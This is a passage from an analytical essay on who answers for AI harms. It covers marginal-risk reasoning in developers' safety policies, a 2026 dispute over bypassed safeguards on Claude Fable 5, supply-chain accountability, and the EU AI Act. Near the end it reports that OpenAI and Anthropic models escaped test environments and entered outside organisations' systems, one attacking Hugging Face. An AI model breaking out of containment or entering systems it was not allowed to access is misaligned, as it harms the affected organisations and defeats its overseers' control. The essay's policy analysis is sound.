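Suppliers A, B and C are already producing as much as they can, so only D can meet extra demand. A new customer might choose A because it has the lowest emissions, but one of A's existing customers would then have to go elsewhere, and D would make one more unit. The new customer's decision therefore adds 10 kilograms, not 5. If every customer used that figure, the total would be 45 × 10 = 450 kilograms, although the suppliers emit only 315.

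The 10 kilograms is correct for one unit more or less, but multiplying it by 45 gives the wrong total. If customers gave up all 45 units together, emissions would fall by 315 kilograms, and a consequential assessment of that decision would give the same figure. The error comes from assessing many small decisions separately and adding up the results, as with the "but for" shares of the wrong dose.

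Brander and colleagues argue that totals are needed because the environment has limits. They cite estimates that humanity could emit between 550 and 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 to 2050 and still keep warming to 2°C. Dividing such a budget among companies and checking whether they keep to it requires figures that add up to the total. A health authority that set a national limit on wrong doses would also need such figures.

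Weidema and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that responsibility is not "a conserved quantity like mass", so several parties can each take full responsibility for the same harm. Brander and colleagues agree, but point out that companies can share responsibility and still keep a correct total. Under the usual rules for corporate carbon accounts, a power station reports its emissions as "scope 1" and its customers report the same emissions as "scope 2". The total is the sum of the scope 1 figures alone. Similarly, the developer, the software firm and the clinic could each take full responsibility for one wrong dose, as long as the health authority counted it once.

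### Choosing which harms to answer for

A consequential assessment needs a decision to assess. At any moment a company could make countless decisions, including many that nobody there has thought of. Weidema and colleagues also hold it responsible for the good it could have done but did not. Brander and colleagues argue that no company could list all those possibilities, even if it could predict the effects of each one perfectly.

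Brander and colleagues also argue that some responsibilities exist before any decision. Parents, for example, are responsible for their children all the time, not just when making a decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *role responsibility*, and Brander and colleagues think producers have a similar responsibility for their supply chains. They compare attributional assessment to ethical theories based on duties and rules, and consequential assessment to theories that judge an action by its results.

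A rule can provide a starting point, which consequences can't. For example, the food company might take responsibility for everything in its physical supply chain, and the clinic for every conversation its patients have with its chatbot. The clinic would then have a reason to read Saturday's conversations without first working out what its patients would have done otherwise.

Brander and colleagues propose using both methods in sequence. The food company first draws up an attributional account, which includes the trawling, and sets a target such as halving the damage in two years. It then uses a consequential assessment to check each plan for meeting the target. Switching to farmed fish would remove the trawling from its account, but according to the assessment, other firms would buy the wild fish and the trawling would continue. The company therefore works with the trawler's owner to fit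 less damaging gear.

A company might still have to choose between a small reduction in the harms on its list and a larger reduction elsewhere. Brander and colleagues suggest reporting both figures, which would encourage the company to choose the larger reduction but not require it. Weidema and colleagues' principle is clearer, because it favours the larger reduction wherever it occurs.

In their rebuttal, *Social responsibility is always consequential* (2019), Weidema and colleagues say that these arguments do not directly challenge their central conclusion. They are largely right about the "must", since both sides want consequential assessments of decisions, but the two sides still disagree about the "may". The example of the four suppliers shows that society needs figures that add up, but not that a company is responsible for damage it cannot change. The fish example addresses that question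 more directly, but it relies on readers sharing the intuition that the company owes something for the fish it buys.

### Marginal risk and what rivals have released

AI developers increasingly use a consequential measure called *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to make a weapon adds little danger if a web search explains it equally well. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing open models by their marginal risk. They found that existing research was not good enough to estimate this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

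The measure is still used for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. But it warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could eventually cause. It also warns that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison.

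The result depends on the baseline, which is whatever the assessor compares the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the research organisation GovAI, lists several baselines a developer could use: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Other industries use marginal risk too. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

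In October 2025 they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table combines some of their history with two current policies, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Developer | What it may do because of rivals |
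| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "[A]djust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
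| April 2026 | Google | Judge that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" if similar models have few safeguards |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, with extra disclosures |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still links to the April 2025 version.

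Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its earlier policy, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite starts from the view that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same argument as the one about the fish, since somebody else would build the model. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

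The current policy also has something close to Brander and colleagues' two steps. Anthropic must describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its models add little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body, must approve the risk report. The policy also becomes stricter if all the rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, because Anthropic promises to match them or delay its own. But no outside authority has to agree with Anthropic's comparisons.

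### When a rival's model is a poor excuse

Those comparisons are difficult to make. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had definitely crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. A developer knows much less about a rival's model, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. The developer could therefore overestimate the danger from the rival's model and weaken its own safeguards in response.

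Even an accurate comparison of two models may not show how much harm the second one adds. If two medical chatbots make the same dosing mistake, the second still adds harm whenever it reaches a patient who would not have used the first. A criminal might also use two models with different strengths to do something that neither model alone would make possible.

Thresholds based on marginal risk can also produce odd results. According to Williams and colleagues, under Meta's February 2025 framework a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the threatened harm would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attacker could use the other.

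A blog post, *Marginal risk is BS*, makes a moral objection. It imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether the discovery of an equally careless laboratory would make this acceptable. Obviously it would not, but a correct calculation of marginal risk gives the same answer. If the accidents are independent, the monthly chance that at least one laboratory starts a pandemic is

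1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

or 1.99 per cent. The second laboratory therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one.

Another party's recklessness reduces marginal risk much more when one danger can replace the other, as when a criminal could use either of two models. Google's framework is broadly consistent with this distinction, since it mentions other companies' safeguards when describing how Google judges its protections against misuse, but not when describing how it judges those against a model that misbehaves on its own.

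The laboratory calculation also changes when the risks are very large. *Marginal risk is BS* argues that, with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A reader disagreed in a comment, using an example with three developers and independent chances of 80 per cent. If those are the chances of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without one of the developers it would still be 96 per cent, so that developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Each developer can therefore more easily say that its own contribution hardly matters when the others are more dangerous.

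### Ten small steps

The risk can also grow through a series of increases that are each acceptable under the rules. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 per cent a year before any model is available. Ten developers then release one model each, in turn. Each follows the rule that a new model may add no more than 1 percentage point to the risk from the models already available, and each adds exactly that much. Attackers always use the newest model because it is the most capable.

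| Latest release | Chance of an attack per year | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | | |
| First model | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second model | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Fifth model | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |
| Tenth model | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every developer has kept to the rule, but the annual risk has risen from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. If it stayed there for ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 69 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent at the original level.

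*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released. A *pre-AI* baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. Developers don't consistently say which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk increase undetected across the whole ecosystem.

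In the ten-model case, a consequential assessment with a fixed baseline would measure the full increase, and so would an assessment of one large decision, such as a regulator's choice to allow all ten releases under the same rule. Assessments fail to measure the full increase only when each developer compares its own release with the previous one.

Assessing each model separately after all ten releases would be even more misleading. Withdrawing any of the first nine models would change nothing, because attackers use the tenth. Withdrawing the tenth would reduce the risk by 1 point, because attackers would go back to the ninth. The separate results therefore add up to 1 point, which is far too low because the models together added 10. In the example of the four suppliers, the same method gave a total that was too high.

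An attributional assessment would start with the 10 points and divide them by a rule, perhaps giving 1 to each developer. This would make the total hard to overlook, but assessors would have to measure it first. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is usually harder to measure than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. The equal shares would also be a poor guide to action, since they don't reflect that withdrawing the third model alone would achieve nothing.

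A fixed baseline is not entirely fair either. If a regulator allowed a total increase of 5 points, the first five developers would use up the allowance. The sixth would have to stay out of the market, even though its model would add no more risk than each of the others. The regulator could instead require all six to reduce their risks, but then it would be regulating the ecosystem rather than judging one release.

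### Two models suspended in June 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows how much can depend on the baseline. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

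The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported further tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them. Compared with what those models already allowed, the bypass gave attackers no new ability to find these flaws.

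The government's reasoning is less clear. According to Anthropic, the original letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. When the controls ended on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

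Officials could reasonably have compared the bypass with Fable 5 working as intended. By that baseline, the bypass did make a difference, because the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. An official might have cared less about those particular flaws than about whether the safeguards would fail again on a more dangerous request. Anthropic answered that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and that the bypass had reached only this safety margin, not the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

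Anthropic's tests might even have strengthened the case for restrictions if the baseline had been the technology of 2023. If several public models could help attackers in ways no tool could a few years earlier, an official might have concluded that all of them needed stronger safeguards. Riegler and colleagues, who were not involved in the dispute, describe it as a disagreement about "what was gained, by which component, over what baseline".

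The dispute ended with stronger safeguards but no agreed baseline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic was right that attackers could find those flaws with other models, the new classifier did little to stop them and made ordinary programming slightly harder.

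Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious such a bypass is. One of its four criteria is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Comparing a bypass with today's tools makes sense when deciding how urgently to fix it. But as public models improve, the same bypass will score lower on that criterion, even if attackers can do more damage than before. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the overall danger is low, unless someone also compares the bypass with the tools available at a fixed date.

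## Who can see the harm, prevent it and answer for it?

In the clinic case, the engineer who told the chatbot to be brief did not know that nobody at the clinic read its weekend conversations, and the manager who drew up the nurse's rota did not know about the instruction. Either of them might have prevented the wrong dose if they had known what the other knew. Dividing responsibility for the harm afterwards does not help the patient, who needed someone with the power to remove the danger to see it in time.

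### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about anyone further away.

In a chain of developer, software firm and clinic, the firm deals with both of the others. But some developers sell their models through a cloud company's platform, and the firm might sell its chatbot through a reseller. The chain then has five members: developer, cloud company, software firm, reseller and clinic. If each member can see two steps along the chain, the firm still knows about everyone, but the developer and the clinic can see only as far as the firm. If each can see only one step, the firm has no contact with the developer or any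 clinic.

Knowing who a partner is may not help much either. Developers often know little about how their customers use a model, and customers rarely have access to the model or to details of how the developer trained and tested it. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a small-scale version of this problem. Each organisation in the chain can add standing instructions to a model but can see only its own. The software firm might ask for brief answers without knowing that the developer had already done so.

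The chain can also change from one use to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a video service detects a face and triggers a second company's service to identify the person, which may then trigger a third to raise an alert. Nobody can list everyone involved until the system has produced its result.

This is a problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing how a model was made and where people use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows enough about both, so managing risk is arguably the wrong way to regulate such services. That conclusion seems too strong for the clinic, where one conversation between the firm and the practice manager could have supplied the missing fact. It is more convincing for a developer with thousands of customers. Like banks, developers could check who their customers are and what they want the model for, but Cobbe and colleagues note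 that such checks would let them see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

This argument is mostly conceptual. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that evidence about which organisations supply which others is still relatively underdeveloped. That makes it hard to say how long a typical chain is, or how often someone in it cannot see a fact that matters.

Some of the ignorance also has commercial causes. A large developer depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the developer for its whole product. The developer can therefore offer a standard contract that disclaims responsibility for what happens when people use its service but lets it change or withdraw the service at will. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum similarly complained that software companies demanded strong ownership rights over their programs while denying responsibility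 for what the programs did.

### Modular work and displaced responsibility

Engineers usually build large software from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily accepted that AI could do harm, but usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

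Developers' views of who was responsible for harm depended on their own place in the supply chain. A researcher working on general methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing parts said he was not fully responsible for the parts, and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further down the chain, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence companies was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

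These statements seem to have been sincere. The translation engineer began by apologising that his project was too simple to interest ethics researchers. Others lacked the knowledge to judge. A student building software to detect cancer in X-rays said he did not know what an X-ray machine looked like, so he could not tell how the machine might have affected his data.

People took more responsibility when they had some contact with those affected. A client asked one engineer's team to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, in which people worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went elsewhere. Another interviewee knew all his product's current clients but expected to lose track of what they did with it if he ever had 10,000.

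The sample was small, and Widder and Nafus found some participants through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. They also predate the release of ChatGPT. Some of the interviewees were right that they had little power to prevent harm, just as a person who makes pipe-making equipment has very little power over guns. But the translation engineer could have checked his demonstration for bias before publishing it.

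Dividing the work into modules does not make the finished system modular, so the engineers can still lack a reliable way to assign blame when something goes wrong. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that make faults easier to find and isolate in conventional ones. A car maker can remove a faulty brake and test it on a bench, but the software firm cannot remove the part of the model that answers questions about doses. The answer also depends on the firm's instructions and reference work. Neumann and Singh, who study how such parts affect one another, borrow the image of a blended soup, in which a cook may be unable to tell which ingredient tastes wrong.

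### Duties that follow control and foresight

Cobbe and colleagues would assign accountability according to what each party does and controls, regardless of its contracts. The EU's highest court has taken a similar approach to personal data. It has held that an organisation that influences how data is used can be responsible for that use even if it never sees the data, but that it is generally not responsible for earlier or later stages that it doesn't influence.

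*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests four criteria: what a party contributed, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. Riegler and colleagues, who studied the flaw-finding pipeline built around a very small model, propose that a system should be assessed by whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do.

Control or foresight alone would be a poor test. The cloud company could switch off the clinic's chatbot in a moment, but it has no idea what the chatbot tells patients. A pharmacist elsewhere may know that chatbots often forget about kidneys but has no power over this one. When both are required, the duties in the clinic case might look like this:

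| Party | What it controls | What it could foresee | Duty that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | How the model answers questions about doses | People will ask for medical advice | Test those answers and publish the results, with the test conditions |
| Software firm | The instructions, the reference work and whether the chatbot may name a dose | Some patients will have weak kidneys, and a brief answer may leave out a question | Test the complete chatbot on such patients and tell clinics about its limits |
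| Clinic | The staff rota and the hours when patients can use the chatbot | Patients will ask about medicines on Saturdays | Have somebody read the conversations, or switch the chatbot off |
| Patient | Whether to take the dose | Very little, since the answer looks reliable | None |

These duties stay the same when another party is added to the list, whereas each party's share of a harm would shrink. The test also gives a reason to leave out the patient, who could not reasonably have foreseen the mistake.

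If the rule covered only what each party actually foresaw, it would reward ignorance. The technical lead who avoided customers would have fewer duties than a colleague who met them. The rule therefore has to cover what a careful person in the same position would have found out, which makes looking for harms they don't yet know about part of the duty. But it is hard to say how far anyone must look. A careful software firm would ask who reads the conversations at weekends, but it might not think to ask whether patients forward the answers to relatives.

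Harms that arise from a combination of factors, such as a brief chatbot answer and a weekend when the clinic is unstaffed, are even harder to deal with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that such a risk may not appear until people use the system. A duty to pass on information would help. With little effort, the firm could warn clinics that the chatbot sometimes names a dose without asking about kidneys, and the clinic could tell the firm when nobody is on duty.

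A company could also give up control to escape its duties, for example by publishing its model's weights. Riegler and colleagues answer that such a developer must test the model thoroughly before release, while one that hosts its model must keep monitoring it, since it can still observe how people use it. They want both kinds of developer to publish their capability results as lower bounds and describe how they obtained them.

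Some laws already work this way. Riegler and colleagues note that under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product must check that component with due care, even if it is free software, and remains responsible for the security of the whole product. But control and foresight are a better guide to who should prevent a harm than to who should pay for it. Riegler and colleagues deliberately leave the question of who should pay to regulators, and the answer under product liability law may be different.

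### One Act with two boundaries

The EU's AI Act assigns duties at two boundaries, the general-purpose model and the complete AI system. The duties for models apply whatever people use them for, while those for systems depend on the use and are heaviest for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Many of these duties are law but do not yet apply.

| What the rules cover | Main duties | When the rules become enforceable |
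| --- | --- | --- |
| All general-purpose models | The provider documents the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopts a copyright policy and summarises the training content | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider also assesses and reduces risks of large-scale harm | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | The provider manages risks, keeps technical records, designs for human oversight and ensures accuracy and robustness; the deployer follows the instructions and assigns competent people to oversee the system | December 2027 |
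| High-risk systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Broadly the same | August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among the large-scale harms. Model providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, although providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year, but it can now demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises an implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how providers must give the AI Office access to their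 models.

The documentation for companies that build on a model extends the accountability horizon a little, because the software firm can learn something from it about the developer's work. The developer learns nothing from it about the clinic.

A chatbot that recommends doses to individual patients would probably count as a medical device, and so probably as a high-risk system in the last row of the table. If so, the software firm and the clinic would have no enforceable high-risk duties until August 2028. The developer already has enforceable duties, but the strictest of them concern catastrophes rather than wrong doses. So for about two years, the Act's main requirements will apply to the developer, which is the company furthest from the patient. In the meantime, the software firm must still ensure that patients know they are talking to an AI, and medical-device and liability law apply.

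There is a case for starting with the models, because there are far fewer developers to supervise and the worst harms on the Commission's list could come from a single model. The rules for high-risk systems also need more work. Riegler and colleagues point out that the Act requires these systems to be "robust" against manipulation but does not define the word in a testable way.

The Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, also affects what people can see. According to the European Commission, it centralises oversight of systems built on general-purpose models with the AI Office, so one authority can examine a system together with the model inside it. It also removes the requirement for a standard plan to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale. This gives companies more flexibility, but makes it easier for them to choose a plan that does not cover weekends.

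A remedy on one side of the boundary between model and product may not fix a fault on the other. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 because of how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train the model. The ban ended after OpenAI told users more about its practices. The authority had acted against the product, but the personal data might already have been embedded in the model, and better notices could not remove it.

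### Modifying a system or a model

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company can take over the duties of a high-risk system's provider by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. The clinic would become a provider if it sold the chatbot under its own brand. It might also become one if it replaced the firm's chatbot with a general assistant that it set up to advise patients on doses.

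Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of this rule. They feared that a company several steps from the developer would become responsible for training and testing requirements it could not meet, while the developer, who could meet them, would have no duties. Some companies might respond by pretending to comply.

The final Act deals with part of this criticism. Developers of general-purpose models now have duties, and under Article 25 the original provider of a system must give the new provider the necessary documents and technical access. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. It seems fair not to make a company support medical use that it forbids. Still, one sentence in the terms of use could leave a small clinic with a provider's duties and very little information.

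A different rule decides when someone who modifies a general-purpose *model* becomes its provider. Under guidance that the Commission published in July 2025, this happens only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original training. The model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is

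1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 4 × 10²⁴

Suppose that the software firm retrains this model on 100 million tokens of medical text. By the same rough formula as before, that takes

6 × 200 billion × 100 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰

operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the original training. The firm could do this more than 33,000 times before it reached the threshold. Retraining can remove safety guardrails long before that point, so the rule is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

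The threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company could use 3 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the large model without becoming its provider. Someone who used 1.2 × 10²³ operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²³ would become a provider, despite using 25 times less compute. Having some threshold makes sense because it spares thousands of small companies the paperwork required of a major developer. But a test of what the modified model can do would reflect the danger better, at least for changes that affect safety training.

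### The scaffold builder's missing role

Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can never make a company the provider of the model under the one-third rule, however much the scaffold adds to what the model can do. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a project that compared publicly ranked scaffolds around one fixed model on 89 computing tasks. Success rates ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. The project's automated search for better scaffolds, used with an open model, also led to the discovery of ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten.

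The obvious reply is that a scaffold builder is the provider of an AI system, and this is often true. The software firm sells a finished chatbot, so it will have a provider's duties if the chatbot is high-risk. Riegler and colleagues give three reasons why other builders may escape:

- The provider's duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, but a company may build a scaffold only for its own tests.
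- Article 25's rule on substantial modification requires an existing high-risk system, and an open general-purpose model may not count as one.
- The duties on general-purpose models fall on the model's developer. Those on companies that build on the model are lighter and mainly concern information, not testing for offensive capability.

They conclude that coverage is uncertain, and none of the Act's usual roles, such as provider, deployer, importer and distributor, was designed for someone who assembles a scaffold. This seems right for a company that builds a powerful hacking tool around an open model and uses it internally. The uncertainty is much less of a problem for commercial products with a high-risk use, because somebody has to put their name on the finished system.

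Judged by control and foresight, the scaffold builder would have a clear duty, because it decides what tools the model has and can measure the result. Riegler and colleagues want the duty to bind evaluators and companies that publish or rely on capability figures, so that a regulator can tell whether a model or its scaffold produced a result. They do not expect criminals to comply, so restricting access to dangerous models would still be necessary.

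### Harm before a model reaches the market

The other gap concerns harm caused during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models left their test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. By the standard of control and foresight, the developer is clearly responsible in such a case, because it built the model, designed the test and chose the safeguards, and no customer was involved. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about what that means for a test that goes wrong.

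On the narrow reading, the Act does not apply. In Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his remarks and also quotes his view that nobody expected this problem when drafting the law. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test.

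An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's model attacked. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

A third argument does not depend on the effect on the market. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The developer would then be at fault for preparing poorly, and the escape would be evidence of that.

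The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape fits it badly. This favours Scannell. But providers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That supports the argument about poor preparation, although a developer could reply that it has no such duty for an experimental model it never sells.

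The choice of reading affects what regulators could do before anyone suffers harm. Under Scannell's reading, the AI Act would cover damage caused by a product but not the same damage caused in a test, though other laws, such as those against computer crime, might still apply. Under the official's reading, the AI Office could act only after an escape had affected somebody in the EU. Only the argument about risk assessment would let the AI Office object to a badly secured test beforehand, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with an exclusion for research.

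The AI Office has already asked developers about their testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

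Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October. Euronews reported that the AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations, which would matter a good deal under the official's interpretation.

The Commission has an accountability horizon too, because it relies largely on developers to learn what happens in their test environments. Its scientific advisers met on 9 October to discuss the loss of control over models and, according to Euronews, worried that many incidents might go unreported. Formal requests help the AI Office learn more about an incident it already knows about, but they are less useful for finding one that a developer has missed or withheld.

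On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or January, and a company that had broken the Act could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has made no finding against either company, and the dispute over the research exclusion remains open. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, so the outcome may affect more than these two companies.
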